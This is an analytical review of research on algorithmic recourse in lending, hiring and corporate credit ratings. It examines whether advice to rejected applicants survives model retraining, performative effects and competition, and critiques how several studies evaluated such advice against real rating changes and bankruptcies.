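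Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on lending and education data, including about 1,000 German credit applicants whose records exist in an original and a corrected version. They found that 67 to 100 per cent of its advice still worked after the model was updated, well above the rate for earlier methods, and that the advice was not substantially harder to follow. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) reported less favourable results. ROAR's advice changed at least half of all the inputs and asked people to move up to 30 times as far as the paper's own method did. With a neural network and one set of criminal-justice records, the average advised move was longer than the distance between the two most different people in the data, so hardly anybody could follow such advice, even if it might survive retraining.

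*Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) lists a later variant of ROAR that guards against changes in the data instead of changes in the weights, and another that trains the model and the advice together. ROAR assumes that an update changes the model only a little, which is plausible for a routine refit but less so when thousands of applicants have just changed the same input.

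Advice can fail over time even if the lender doesn't change its model. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) point out that some unseen circumstances, such as a person's ability, carry over from one application to the next, while others, such as stress, may not. A second application can therefore differ from the first in more than the input the applicant changed. Using records of 10,459 applicants for home-equity credit, they selected people with under 70 per cent of their accounts free of late payments and balances above 50 per cent of their credit limits, then simulated changing these figures to 85 and 20 per cent. The predicted results varied more widely when they assumed that less carried over from the first application. On this view, an adviser can give only a probability of approval.

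### When the advice changes the data

In the research so far, the change in the model comes from outside. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where people following the advice cause the change. Its running example is an employer who screens programmers partly by their activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. If many rejected applicants install tools that generate activity automatically, GitHub activity stops predicting skill, like the minivans in the car insurance example, and it no longer raises applicants' scores once the model is refitted.

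They compare three kinds of advice, all of which look for the least costly change but differ in what the change must achieve:

- A counterfactual explanation finds new inputs that the current model accepts.
- Causal recourse finds an action after which the current model will probably accept the person, once the action's effects on other inputs have worked through.
- Improvement-focused causal recourse finds an action after which the person's outcome will probably be good.

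An example from Plečko and colleagues shows how counterfactual explanations and causal recourse differ. A lender requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit, and an applicant has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5. The counterfactual advice is to earn another 0.5. But if people spend half of any extra income, the applicant needs to earn another 1.0, which is the causal recourse advice. If they spend all of it, no rise in income will be enough. Both kinds of advice aim to change the lender's decision, whereas improvement-focused advice aims to improve repayment itself and relies on an accurate model to detect the improvement.

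König and colleagues then suppose that the lender refits its model on a mixture of old records and records of people who followed the advice. They call advice "performatively valid" if the best possible refitted model still accepts every set of inputs that the original accepted, whatever the proportions of the mixture. They prove that advice is performatively valid if knowing what advice a person followed would not help predict the outcome once the lender can see that person's new inputs. When no hidden factor affects several of the variables at once, this condition can fail only if the advice changes an effect input or if effect inputs influenced who received the advice or what it was.

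#### Advice that changes an effect input

The first failure is easiest to see in an example with two equations:

Y = X_C + U_Y

X_E = Y + U_E

König and colleagues' example is about a psychiatric patient who asks to spend a day outside, but it also fits credit. Y is a borrower's ability to repay, X_C is their spare income, and X_E is an effect input, such as how little of their card limit they use. All three are measured from an average of zero. U_Y and U_E stand for everything unobserved. X_C, U_Y and U_E are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the borrower repays if Y is at least 0.

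The lender sees X_C and X_E but not Y. Each is a reading of Y with an error of the same typical size, so the best estimate of Y is their average. The chance of repayment is

P(Y ≥ 0) = Φ((X_C + X_E) / √2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. A lender that accepts anyone with at least a 50 per cent chance will therefore accept when X_C + X_E is at least 0.

An applicant with X_C = −1 and X_E = 0 has a 24 per cent chance of repaying. Suppose the applicant follows advice to raise X_E to 1, perhaps by getting a higher card limit. The sum is now 0, so the original model predicts a 50 per cent chance of repayment and the lender accepts. But the applicant's spare income has not changed. If the unobserved circumstances are drawn again before the second application, the true chance is Φ(−1), or 16 per cent.

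When the lender refits, it finds two sorts of people with inputs of −1 and 1. Those who had these inputs all along repay half the time, and those who got there by following advice repay 16 per cent of the time. If β is the advised share of the people with given inputs, the new estimate is

(1 − β) · Φ((X_C + X_E) / √2) + β · Φ(X_C)

With equal numbers of each, this comes to 33 per cent. The figure falls below 50 per cent if any of these people followed the advice, because the advice moved them exactly to the approval threshold. The lender now rejects everyone with these inputs, including the people who had them all along.

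Another applicant starts with X_C = 0.5 and X_E = −2 and raises X_E to −0.5. Their true chance is Φ(0.5), or 69 per cent, so the refitted model still accepts them. Thus, as more people change X_E, it gets less weight, and the acceptance rule moves from X_C + X_E ≥ 0 towards X_C ≥ 0.

If the unobserved circumstances stay the same instead, changing X_E leaves everybody's Y unchanged. All the followers had less than a 50 per cent chance before the advice and still do, so the refitted model rejects the second applicant too.

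Improvement-focused advice for the first applicant would be to raise X_C from −1 to 0. With fresh circumstances, their actual chance of repaying becomes 50 per cent. X_E then rises along with Y, so people with any given pair of inputs repay as often as before, and the model needs no correction when it is refitted.

#### Advice on a causal input that also fails

Advice can fail even when it changes only causal inputs. In another of König and colleagues' examples, half of all applicants for a programming job have a degree. Each applicant also has a level of autonomy that the employer cannot see, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Applicants without a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.55, and those with one if it is above 0.45, so a degree helps. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among those without one, only the qualified are.

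The employer accepts all degree holders, since 55 per cent of them are qualified, and all active people without degrees, since all of them are qualified. It rejects inactive people without degrees, who all have autonomy of 0.55 or less, and advises them to get a degree.

When applicants follow the advice and get a degree, only the 18 per cent with autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified as a result. On paper, all the followers now look the same as the original degree holders. If followers make up 20 per cent of the degree holders in the new data, the qualified share of degree holders falls from 55 to about 48 per cent, and the refitted model rejects the whole group. The followers get no interviews after years of study, and the original degree holders lose theirs.

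The advice fails because the employer used GitHub activity to decide whom to reject, and so whom to advise. Activity was a sign of low autonomy in people without degrees, but it stops being informative once they have a degree. A model that ignored effect inputs would avoid the problem, though it might predict much less accurately, and whoever gives the advice may not be able to change the model.

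König and colleagues prove that advice confined to causal inputs is safe under either of two further assumptions. Either the unobserved influences are drawn afresh before the second application, or they stay the same and combine with the other terms in a simple way, for instance by addition or multiplication, so that a person's inputs are as informative about those influences after the change as before. Plečko and colleagues' point about second applications suggests that in real cases, some circumstances often persist while others change.

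#### The experiments

König and colleagues simulated five artificial populations and one based on data about first-year college grades to see how large these effects might be. Each had one input that causes the outcome and one that is an effect of it. In each of ten runs, they had 5,000 rejected people, or 1,000 for the college data, follow the advice. They then refitted the model on data that came one third from these followers, and compared how many followers the original and refitted models accepted.

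| Population | Counterfactual explanation | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, added noise | −94 | −90 to −93 | 0 |
| Linear, multiplied noise | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, added noise | −88 | −87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, multiplied noise | −1 | −1 to −16 | 0 |
| Cubic | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| College grades | −81 | −79 to −81 | 0 |

The figures are percentage-point changes in the acceptance rate. Causal recourse is shown as a range because König and colleagues tried two versions, one that uses the full equations and one that needs only a diagram of what causes what. In the college data, the acceptance rate for people who followed the first two kinds of advice fell by about 80 points when the model was refitted. With improvement-focused advice, the rate didn't fall in any population, even in the three where the theory offers no guarantee. In the cubic population, people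 who followed one version of this advice were more likely to have a good outcome than their new inputs would previously have implied.

The size of the contrast depends heavily on the design. König and colleagues assigned less effort to changing the effect input, so the first two methods chose it, while improvement-focused advice had to recommend the harder change. Had the causal input been easier to change, the first two methods might have recommended it too, and the gap would have been smaller. The 80-point figure may not be typical, since acceptance in the fourth population fell by 1 to 16 points under the same rule for assigning effort.

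The method also had the correct causal model. For the artificial populations, König and colleagues wrote the equations themselves. For the college data, they took a causal diagram from earlier research, fitted equations to it, and used those equations to calculate the grades students would get if they followed the advice, which no real student did. A bank would have to work out which inputs are causes, and if it mistook card utilisation for one, its improvement-focused advice would fail in the same way as the other kinds of advice.

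### Retraining again and again

König and colleagues refit the model once, but lenders refit repeatedly. Each new model changes the advice, which changes the next set of data. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) study whether the model eventually stops changing. They call a model stable if refitting it on the data its advice produces gives the same model.

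Their score is a weighted sum of inputs, with weights w. Each person takes the action a that gains the most score after subtracting its cost, and the action may carry through to other inputs, as when a higher income leads to more savings. If costs rise with the square of the change, the best action is

a = (κ/2) · C⁻¹ · G · w

Here C measures how hard each input is to change, G describes how a change in one input affects the others, and κ sets how strongly people respond. Doubling κ doubles every change. The applicant's own inputs do not appear in the formula, so everybody gets the same advice. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but the advice is not tailored to each person's finances.

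The danger in refitting is overshoot. People respond more to an input with a heavy weight, so the refit lowers that weight. They then respond less, and the next refit raises it again. These swings shrink and the weights settle if people respond mildly, but the swings may never die out if people respond strongly. Avasarala and colleagues prove that the cycle settles when κ is small enough, and they test it on two sets of loan data.

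The first data set is semi-synthetic, with equations from earlier research generating both the outcome and the seven inputs: gender, age, education, loan amount, loan duration, income and savings. With full refitting, the weights settled quickly at low values of κ but failed to settle at 5, 10 and 15. The second data set covers 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, with 23 inputs condensed into six. On this set, the weights settled within a few rounds of full refitting at every value of κ tried. Moving the weights only a small step each round gave steadier but slower progress on both sets, and did not always reach the stopping point.

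With constants estimated from the data, the proof's guarantee that refitting settles applies only when κ is below about 0.00000001. On the Taiwanese data, refitting settled at values hundreds of millions of times larger. Avasarala and colleagues attribute the gap to a worst-case estimate in the proof. The theorem therefore gives lenders almost no guidance on when refitting is safe, and the experiments cover only two datasets.

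A model that took people's responses into account also predicted better than one that ignored them, and its advantage grew with κ. When Avasarala and colleagues prevented direct changes to savings in the first set of calculations, or to the credit limit in the second, both still changed substantially because changes to other inputs affected them.

Avasarala and colleagues fitted a model to the defaults in the Taiwanese records and used its predicted probabilities as the outcome, rather than the defaults themselves. They then used regressions on the same records to estimate how each action affects those probabilities. If customers with high credit limits default less often because banks give high limits to safe customers, a regression can wrongly attribute the lower default rate to the limit itself. The experiment therefore tests whether refitting settles, assuming that the fitted relationships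 are causal. It measures prediction error, not how many people who followed the advice would have got a loan.

### When places are limited

When a lender can make only a limited number of loans, advice can fail even if the model never changes, because the cutoff depends on who else applies. Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*. Four people apply for two places, and the cutoff falls at 0.51. The two who miss out raise their scores to about 0.51 and reapply alongside two newcomers, one of whom scores higher. That leaves one place for the two reapplicants, so one of them is rejected despite following the advice.

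An early simulation, *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023), followed applicants over time as they competed with newcomers and with others who had acted on advice. The advice was reliable under only a few of the conditions tested.

Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, isolates the effect of competition by keeping the scoring model fixed and accepting a fixed share of applicants. If 100 people apply for 40 places and advice brings 30 of the 60 rejected applicants exactly up to the old cutoff, those 30 gain almost nothing, because the 40 already accepted are at or above the cutoff and keep their places. To get in, a rejected applicant has to outscore someone already accepted, who then loses their place.

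Jabbari's experiments support this on four public data sets, two about credit and two about income, and on two artificial ones. Following advice to reach the original cutoff took effort and barely raised people's acceptance rate compared with no advice.

Jabbari then let the decision-maker plan for the whole group by choosing whom to advise and what score each person should aim for. Each person could change by only a limited amount, normally 0.75, which in the real data is enough to move one numerical input by three quarters of a standard deviation. The simplest plan gave everybody the same higher target. Others set personal targets, with or without a choice of whom to advise. Personal targets achieved the highest acceptance rates but required more change, and the common target often reached low and moderate acceptance rates with less.

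The acceptance rates here are averages over everyone first rejected, including people who received no advice, so they understate how often advice worked for those who got it. They also cannot exceed 67 per cent, because with 40 places per 100 applicants, at most 40 of the 60 people first rejected can get in. In one data set on Californian incomes, raising the budget from 0.25 to 1.5 lifted the acceptance rate under the most flexible plan from 9.6 to 51.4 per cent and the average cost from 0.05 to 1.11. The common target reached about the same acceptance rate at an average cost of 0.61. At 51.4 per cent, about 31 of every 40 places would go to people first rejected, displacing as many people who were first accepted.

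Choosing whom to advise mainly prevents wasted effort. In one artificial population, advising everyone who could reach their target, instead of a selected group, raised the acceptance rate only from 13.9 to 14.4 per cent, while the average effort spent on failed attempts more than doubled, from 0.050 to 0.121. But selection can also benefit groups unequally. In a test on US income records, the plan, which was not designed to treat men and women equally, advised 84 per cent of eligible men and 67 per cent of eligible women. Men's acceptance rate rose by about 23 percentage points, compared with 11 for women.

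In Jabbari's model, people who change their inputs become as qualified as anyone else with those inputs, so gaming cannot occur. A lender that replaces 31 borrowers with 31 higher scorers should therefore end up with better borrowers if its scores are accurate. If some people following the advice had only hidden debt, they could displace people more likely to repay. For the real data, qualification is the output of a neural network fitted to the records.

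Ceccon and colleagues simulate competition over time. New people keep arriving, and rejected applicants may give up, make only some of the advised changes, or wait before reapplying. When the advice aimed at the last cutoff, only about 40 per cent of those who followed it in full and reapplied succeeded. Their method, which learns by trial and error how much higher to aim, could raise this to around 95 per cent. But the higher targets were harder to reach, so fewer people followed the advice in full and reapplied. Guaranteeing the advice for five rounds instead of one reduced that number further, because the target had to allow for more future competition.

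With several lenders, rejected applicants could spread out instead of all competing for the same places. Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025), in *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, treat this as a matching problem, in which a central planner assigns each person to a lender whose requirements they can meet with little effort. Some people miss out if there are too few places overall, but everyone can have the lender whose requirements are easiest for them if each lender has enough places for the people it suits best. Competing banks have no such planner, and each can advise applicants only on its own cutoff.

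### What the simulations assume about applicants

None of these simulations measures how real applicants behave. König and colleagues have every rejected person carry out the advice exactly, and Avasarala and colleagues have everyone choose the best action given costs that the researchers set. Jabbari also assumes full compliance, except in a test where each person follows the advice with a fixed probability. On German credit data, the acceptance rate was 31.2 per cent when everyone followed the advice and 20.9 per cent when half did. The rate fell by only about a third, partly because those who acted faced less competition. Chance decided who acted in that test, but in reality people with spare money may be more likely to act.

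Ceccon and colleagues come closest to simulating realistic behaviour. They allow for people getting discouraged or failing, and draw on research about people who reapply to medical school. The probabilities are still assumptions, and borrowers may give up for different reasons from medical school applicants.

To replace these assumptions, researchers would need records of the same people before and after they acted on advice. Plečko and colleagues designed methods to learn from such records, but had to test them on simulated data. Even real records would cover only people whom the lender had rejected and who then chose to act. If those people differ from the rest in ways the lender cannot see, their results will not show what the same advice would do for everyone else.

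## What tests on past company accounts show

Listed American companies publish accounts every quarter, and rating agencies announce their decisions. A researcher can therefore draw up advice from one quarter's accounts and see what each company had changed by the next. But the companies never received the advice, so this test can show only whether those that were upgraded happened to make changes similar to the ones advised.

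*A Sparsity Algorithm with Applications to Corporate Credit Rating* (Wang, Chen and Florescu, 2021) is the closest attempt to check such advice against real ratings. In a 2021 master's thesis on the same work, Chen describes the goal as helping listed companies improve their ratings. A journal version followed in 2023, with Bingyang Wen as a fourth author, but the figures below come from the 2021 preprint.

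### From accounts to a list of changes

Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the S&P ratings of companies in healthcare, information technology and finance from their quarterly accounts. The accounts came from Compustat, a commercial database with 332 items per company. The researchers dropped items that companies in a given sector do not report, which left about 295 per sector as inputs. For each company, the network gives a probability for every possible rating, such as 60 per cent for BB+ and 30 per cent for BBB-.

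They then marked the items that a company cannot realistically change, including goodwill, pension adjustments, depreciation, taxes, and losses from floods and fires. This "mask" left 87 changeable items in healthcare, 87 in IT and 86 in finance. Some of the exclusions are debatable. The mask rules out share repurchases and banks' regulatory capital ratios, so the method's advice can never include stopping buybacks or raising a bank's capital ratio, although either would usually make lenders safer.

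The search for advice resembles that of Wachter and colleagues. It looks for a set of changes δ that minimises

λ · mismatch(F(x + w∘δ), target rating) + Σ|δᵢ|

Here x is the company's current accounts, F is the network's list of probabilities, and w is the mask, which multiplies each change by 1 if the item can be changed and by 0 if it cannot. The target is normally one notch above the current rating. The mismatch depends on the logarithm of the probability the network gives the target, so it is about 2.3 when that probability is 10 per cent and 0.1 when it is 90 per cent. The last term, the distance, is the total size of the changes.

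In practice this search changed every item it was allowed to change, which is little use to a finance director. Wang and colleagues therefore ranked the changes by their size relative to each item's current value. They tested the largest change alone, then the largest two together, and so on up to a fixed limit, and kept a combination that made the network predict the better rating. If no combination worked, they raised λ and searched again. If repeated attempts failed, they concluded that the company could not improve its rating under the model.

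The researchers first tried the method on invented data with five inputs, only two of which affected the rating. The plain search changed all five, while the shortened lists contained fewer than 1.2 inputs on average, so the method can discard irrelevant inputs when the data are simple. But in one example, an irrelevant input came first on the list because its starting value was close to zero, which made its relative change large. It rose by 0.0054 from 0.0031, a relative change of 174 per cent, while the input that mattered moved from −1.38 to 0.15, a relative change of 111 per cent.

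Company accounts contain many items that are exactly zero, and any change from zero is infinitely large in relative terms. Wang and colleagues ignored these items in their first version, then treated any change to them as a change of 100 per cent in the final version. Under that rule, adding a trivial amount to an empty line counts as a larger change than halving the company's debt.

### How the lists compared with real upgrades

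Wang and colleagues took companies whose ratings had gone up and drew up advice from their accounts for the quarter before the rise. They then counted how many of the suggested items had changed in the next quarter's accounts. In the first version, the match was 85 per cent in healthcare, 87 per cent in IT and 77 per cent in finance. In the final version, it was 61, 53 and 37 per cent.

How good these results are depends on how often the items change anyway. Most companies' cash, sales and unpaid bills differ from one quarter to the next, whatever happens to their ratings. The preprint reports how many changeable items changed on average but does not compare this with the match rates. In healthcare, an average of 59 of the 87 changeable items changed, or 68 per cent. A list of all 87 items would therefore have matched 68 per cent of the time, and a random list would have matched at the same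 rate on average.

| Sector | Changeable items | Number that changed | Match for a random list | Match, items at zero ignored | Match, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 87 | 59 | 68% | 85% | 61% |
| IT | 87 | 62 | 71% | 87% | 53% |
| Finance | 86 | 48 | 56% | 77% | 37% |

The final version did worse than a random list in all three sectors, by 7 percentage points in healthcare and 19 in the other two, probably because it favors items at zero. A software company with no inventory this quarter will probably have none next quarter either, so a list that includes inventory is unlikely to match what the company changed. The match rate is not evidence that the advice was good, but it doesn't prove that the advice was bad either, since a company might gain from changing something that other upgraded companies left alone.

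The first version beat the random rate in the table, but its lists contained only items that were not at zero, which are more likely to change. A fair comparison would use the share of non-zero changeable items that changed. The preprint does not report that share, which could easily be as high as the match rate. Suppose that 18 of the 87 healthcare items were at zero and stayed there. The 59 changes then all occurred among the other 69 items, and a random list drawn from those would match 86 per cent of the time, against the 85 per cent that Wang and colleagues found. About 16 items that stayed at zero in IT, and about 23 in finance, would account for the whole result in those sectors.

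The first version's lists were also long, averaging 54 items in healthcare. If only 69 items were eligible and 10 of them stayed the same, any list of 54 would contain at least 44 that changed, so even the worst possible list would match 81 per cent of the time.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that the algorithm "captures the majority of features" that went on to change. This claim concerns a different measure, the share of changed items that appeared on the list. Multiplying the average list length by the match rate gives a rough estimate of how many changes each version captured. The first version captured about 46 of the 59 changes in healthcare, 53 of 62 in IT and 44 of 48 in finance. The final version captured about 14, 13 and 12, or roughly a quarter at best. The claim therefore holds for the first version, but its lists were long, and a list of every item would have captured every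 change. The claim also appears in the abstract of the journal version, *A sparsity algorithm for finding optimal counterfactual explanations* (2023).

Even a match well above the base rate would have been weak evidence, because the test ignored the direction and size of each change. If the advice was to raise cash by 20 per cent and cash fell by 2 per cent, that counted as a match. Wang and colleagues also tested only companies that won upgrades. If the accounts of companies with unchanged or lower ratings matched their own lists just as often, the match would be unrelated to upgrades. The preprint gives neither the number of upgrades in the test nor a margin of error. An upgrade may also reflect several years of work, or a change in the business that never appears in the accounts, so the last quarter's changes may not explain it.

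Wang and colleagues ask what would happen if a company took their advice and reached the targets by the next quarter, and call this "a question hard to answer". They also published both versions of their method, remarking that papers usually show only the last and best attempt. The first version's results make it much easier to see how strongly the match depends on the treatment of zeros.

### Whether a company could produce the altered accounts

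The method uses the same network to guide its search and to check whether the rating has improved, so every list it returns counts as a success. Wang and colleagues say they have to assume this network is very accurate, but they give no figure for its accuracy in the preprint. They treat the match between the lists and real changes as evidence of accuracy, but it can't be evidence if a random list matches those changes equally well.

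A network that predicts ratings well from real accounts may still be wrong about altered ones. In real accounts, total assets equal liabilities plus shareholders' equity, so a company that repays 50 million of debt from cash reports 50 million less in both debt and cash. The method doesn't require altered accounts to balance, so the search can lower the debt and leave the cash unchanged, as if the debt had disappeared without being repaid.

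The mask adds to the problem by holding income taxes and earnings per share at their old values. If the search raises sales and profit, the altered accounts show a more profitable company that pays the same tax and earns the same amount per share. No real company could file such accounts, and the network has never rated any like them. Anyone following the list would have to change other items to make the accounts add up, which could undo the benefit, as Ustun and colleagues warned.

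A better search would change a few decisions, such as repaying debt or issuing shares, and recalculate the full accounts, so each suggestion would describe accounts a company could file.

### What "effort" measures

Wang and colleagues define "effort" as the distance between the old accounts and the altered ones. They measure it either by counting the items that change or by taking the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which gives most weight to the largest changes. They report that the changes they advise take less effort than those companies actually made before an upgrade.

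By number, the advice covered fewer items than really changed. The final lists contained 23 items in healthcare, 25 in IT and 33 in finance, about 40 to 70 per cent of the real number, which is still a lot for managers to aim at. By the second measure, the advised changes were much smaller than the real ones in IT and finance but larger in healthcare, at 5,239 against 4,263. A company's accounts also change for many reasons besides its rating. An advised change smaller than the real one shows that less was enough to alter the network's prediction, but the agency might have required more.

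The preprint's other main finding is that higher-rated companies need more effort to improve further. For IT companies, the second measure averages 387 for a move from BBB- to BBB, 1,372 from A- to A, and 108,400 from AA+ to AAA. Figures of this size suggest that Wang and colleagues measured the changes in money, without adjusting for company size. A 5 per cent cut in debt is 50 million dollars for a company that owes 1 billion and 5 billion for one that owes 100 billion. If the top-rated companies are also the largest, they will seem to need far more effort even when the change is small relative to their size.

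The number of items, which does not depend on size in the same way, rises far less, averaging 22, 28 and 27 for the same three moves. The AAA figure is also based on only 15 quarterly observations, which could all come from one company over less than four years. Dividing every amount by the company's total assets would show how much of the pattern remains after adjusting for size.

Wang and colleagues also asked whether moving from speculative to investment grade takes extra effort. In IT, moving from BB+ to BBB- took almost four times as much effort as the next step up, but in healthcare and finance it took less, and they report no clear pattern. They add that an average for each rating can hide large differences in how far individual companies are from the next rating.

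### A causal diagram for a Japanese bank's ratings

Causal methods are meant to account for how changing one item affects the others. In *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery*, Takahashi, Shimizu and Tanaka (2024) applied one such method to ratings that Shiga Bank, a Japanese regional bank, had given to 14,018 business customers. They reduced the bank's grades to two, high and low, and trained a model to predict them from five inputs: industry, capital stock, number of employees, annual sales, and "total liabilities and equity" (the total of one side of the balance sheet).

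They let an algorithm estimate from the data which inputs affect which others, after telling it that industry affects everything else. In the diagram it produced, capital affects the balance-sheet total and sales, and the balance-sheet total also affects sales. They then scored each input by how much setting it to different values would change the model's prediction, once the effects on other inputs had worked through:

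score = P(low grade | input set to a lower value) − P(low grade | input set to a higher value)

An input's score is the most that the share of companies getting a low grade would change if the input moved from one value to another. For example, if 70 per cent of companies would get a low grade with little capital and 20 per cent with a lot, capital would score 0.5.

Industry was the most important input. It may well explain much about the bank's grades, but it makes poor advice, since a building firm can't become a pharmacy to get a better rating. Capital mattered far more with the diagram than without it, because raising capital in the calculation also raises sales and the balance-sheet total. Sales and the number of employees mattered less.

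The easiest advice for a company to follow is more worrying. Takahashi and colleagues found that raising an input's value would often turn a predicted low grade into a high one, and suggest using this finding to decide what a low-rated company might change. A company can raise one such input, total liabilities and equity, by borrowing money and leaving it in the bank. The model has no input for debt or profit, so it cannot distinguish this borrowing from growth funded by shareholders.

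The diagram may also be wrong. On artificial data that met the algorithm's assumptions, using an estimated diagram reduced the average error in the scores from 0.171 to 0.003. The algorithm assumes that unexplained variation does not follow a bell curve. When it did, the average error was 0.361 with an estimated diagram and 0.191 without one, so an adviser with the wrong diagram can do worse than one who ignores causes. Takahashi and colleagues judged the diagram for the bank's customers by whether it agreed with what people know about business.

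In König and colleagues' terms, this is closer to causal recourse than to improvement-focused recourse, because the diagram ends at the bank's grade and does not include repayment. Takahashi and colleagues also did not follow the companies to see whether those that raised their capital later received better grades.

### Advice for banks that a model expects to fail

Predicting failure instead of a rating removes one source of error, since the model learns from what happened to companies rather than from an agency's opinion of them. In *Explainable bank failure prediction models*, Gunonu, Altun and Cavus (2024; published in a journal in 2026) trained models on American banks from 2008 to 2014 and tested them on banks from 2014 to 2023. They then produced advice for two banks that the model predicted would fail.

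Bank A was losing money, with a return on equity of −20.47 per cent. The advice was to raise that return to 1.72 per cent, increase the leverage ratio (a measure of capital) from 7.63 to 8.05 per cent, and cut the net interest margin from 3.27 to 0.89 per cent. The margin is what a bank earns on its loans and investments minus what it pays for funds, so Bank A would have to become profitable while giving up most of its main source of income.

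A fourth change is harder to spot. The advice was to multiply one input, the bank's risk-based capital ratio divided by its total assets, by 73. Unless the capital ratio rose enormously, Bank A would have to shrink to a small fraction of its size. The method builds its advice from similar banks in the data that the model predicts will survive, and it seems to have used a tiny one with a thin margin. Bank A could match that bank's figures without gaining whatever kept it in business.

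Bank B received three options, all with a slightly higher leverage ratio. One added a lower cost of funds, which any bank would welcome, and another added a lower interest margin. For the third, the bank is advised in the text to reduce the measure of capital relative to size, but that measure rises sixfold in the accompanying figures.

Gunonu and colleagues conclude that a bank can avert the predicted failure by following such advice. Their evidence is that the model changes its prediction and that the advice scores well on closeness, brevity and realism. They had records of banks up to 2023 but did not check whether banks that moved in the advised directions survived more often. The model predicted later failures well, but its published scores are consistent with a test on about 930 cases with only six or seven failures. Accurate predictions for banks that behaved normally are also weak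 evidence of what would happen to a bank that cut its margin by three quarters to change the model's prediction.

*Identifying Evidence Subgraphs for Financial Risk Detection* (2025) applies a similar tool, counterfactual reasoning, to three sets of company bankruptcies to find the evidence behind a prediction of risk. It does not advise companies on what to change.

### Real changes and real bankruptcies

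Xinlin Wang's doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, *From Data to Decision* (2025), estimated how changes that companies had actually made affected their chance of bankruptcy within a year. The data come from filings by small and medium-sized companies in Luxembourg, which must report events such as new managers, a new address, a merger or a change in capital.

Of the companies that reported a change, 20 per cent went bankrupt, compared with 9 per cent of those that reported none. (Bankruptcies are much more common in this sample than among Luxembourg companies in general.) Replacing a manager could ruin a company, but it is more likely that companies in trouble replace their managers. The effect of a change is therefore hard to measure, because a simple comparison would count bankruptcies caused by earlier trouble as effects of the change.

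Wang tried to correct for this by using each company's accounts and basic details to predict what would have happened with and without the change. This works only if those records cover everything that affects both the decision to act and the risk of failure. A manager who knows that a large customer is about to leave may act before the accounts show any sign of it. Wang also defines the effect as the outcome with the change minus the outcome without it, and codes bankruptcy as 1, so a positive effect would mean more bankruptcies. Yet Wang interprets a positive effect as protection. The finding that changes to business details and activities had the largest effect is therefore hard to use as advice.

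### A test that would settle the matter

Wang, Chen and Florescu's data could be used for a better test than the one they ran. A researcher could train the network on early years only, then use it without retraining to draw up advice for every company in later years, including those whose ratings stayed the same or fell. The advice would give a direction and an amount for each item. The researcher could then compare companies that moved at least halfway to their targets with companies that did not, matching them by sector, starting rating and quarter. The researcher could also measure how closely each company followed advice meant for a different company. If that predicted upgrades equally well, tailoring the advice would have added nothing to the prediction.

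Matching by quarter matters because upgrades are more common in some periods than others, and advice tested in a year with many upgrades would look effective even if it did nothing. S&P Global Ratings' *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025) reports 0.61 downgrades for every upgrade in 2024, compared with 0.82 the year before. S&P Global's *All Credit Research* (2026) reports that downgrades outnumbered upgrades in October 2026 for the first time since May.

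Companies with the same rating also differ in their prospects. SAS's *New risk model sets benchmark for accuracy in predicting credit rating changes* describes a model that ranks companies by their chances of an upgrade, a downgrade or no change. Such a forecast, made before the advice is given, could help researchers compare companies that were equally likely to be upgraded. It would still miss anything managers know that isn't in the data, as in Luxembourg.

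Random assignment would deal with that. A researcher would recruit companies that want a better rating, write advice for all of them, and deposit it with a third party before anyone acts. A lottery would then decide which companies receive it. The others could receive advice based on agencies' published thresholds, to test whether the algorithm's advice works better than a much simpler method. The agency's analysts should not know which companies are in which group.

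The comparison should include every company that received the advice, even those that ignored it, because companies able to follow it were probably healthier to begin with. The researcher would first compare the agency's own ratings one or two years later. The researcher should also record whether each company reached its targets by repaying debt or by moving it out of the accounts.

If the advised group gets better ratings, the advice is valid. Testing whether the companies themselves improved takes two comparisons of later defaults. If the advised group as a whole defaults less often than the other group, the advice has made companies safer. If advised companies that reach BBB- default more often than other companies with that rating, the rating overstates their safety. Both can be true if advised companies became safer, but by less than their new rating implies.

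The number of companies needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates of the event without and with the advice. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is none. If the advice raised the share of companies upgraded from 10 to 15 per cent, the test would need about 680 companies in each group. If it halved defaults from 2 to 1 per cent, it would need about 2,300, and if it halved them from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, about 23,500.

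Defaults are rare outside the lowest ratings. S&P Global Ratings counted 130 companies that had a rating at the start of 2024 and defaulted during the year, and 97 of them started in CCC/C, near the bottom of its scale. A trial among CCC/C companies could produce an answer within a few years, but it might not apply to a BB+ company hoping to reach investment grade. To study companies like that, researchers would probably have to pool several years of trials or settle for earlier signs of trouble, such as broken loan conditions and emergency refinancing, as long as the advice did not target those signs too.

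## How companies respond to the thresholds rating agencies publish

The companies in Wang and colleagues' test never saw the researchers' advice, but many companies get something similar from the agency that rates them. In its published reports, S&P Global Ratings often names the level of a financial ratio at which it might lower a company's rating. In March 2011, for example, it wrote that Marriott, the hotel company, could lose its BBB rating if spending on investments and share repurchases brought its debt-to-EBITDA ratio too close to 3.5.

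This is close to algorithmic recourse. S&P names an input and a value for a specific company, and because S&P supplies them itself, nobody has to build a model to imitate its method. The main difference is that these thresholds usually describe how to keep a rating. S&P's reports also discuss what might lead to an upgrade, but the research so far is mostly about avoiding downgrades.

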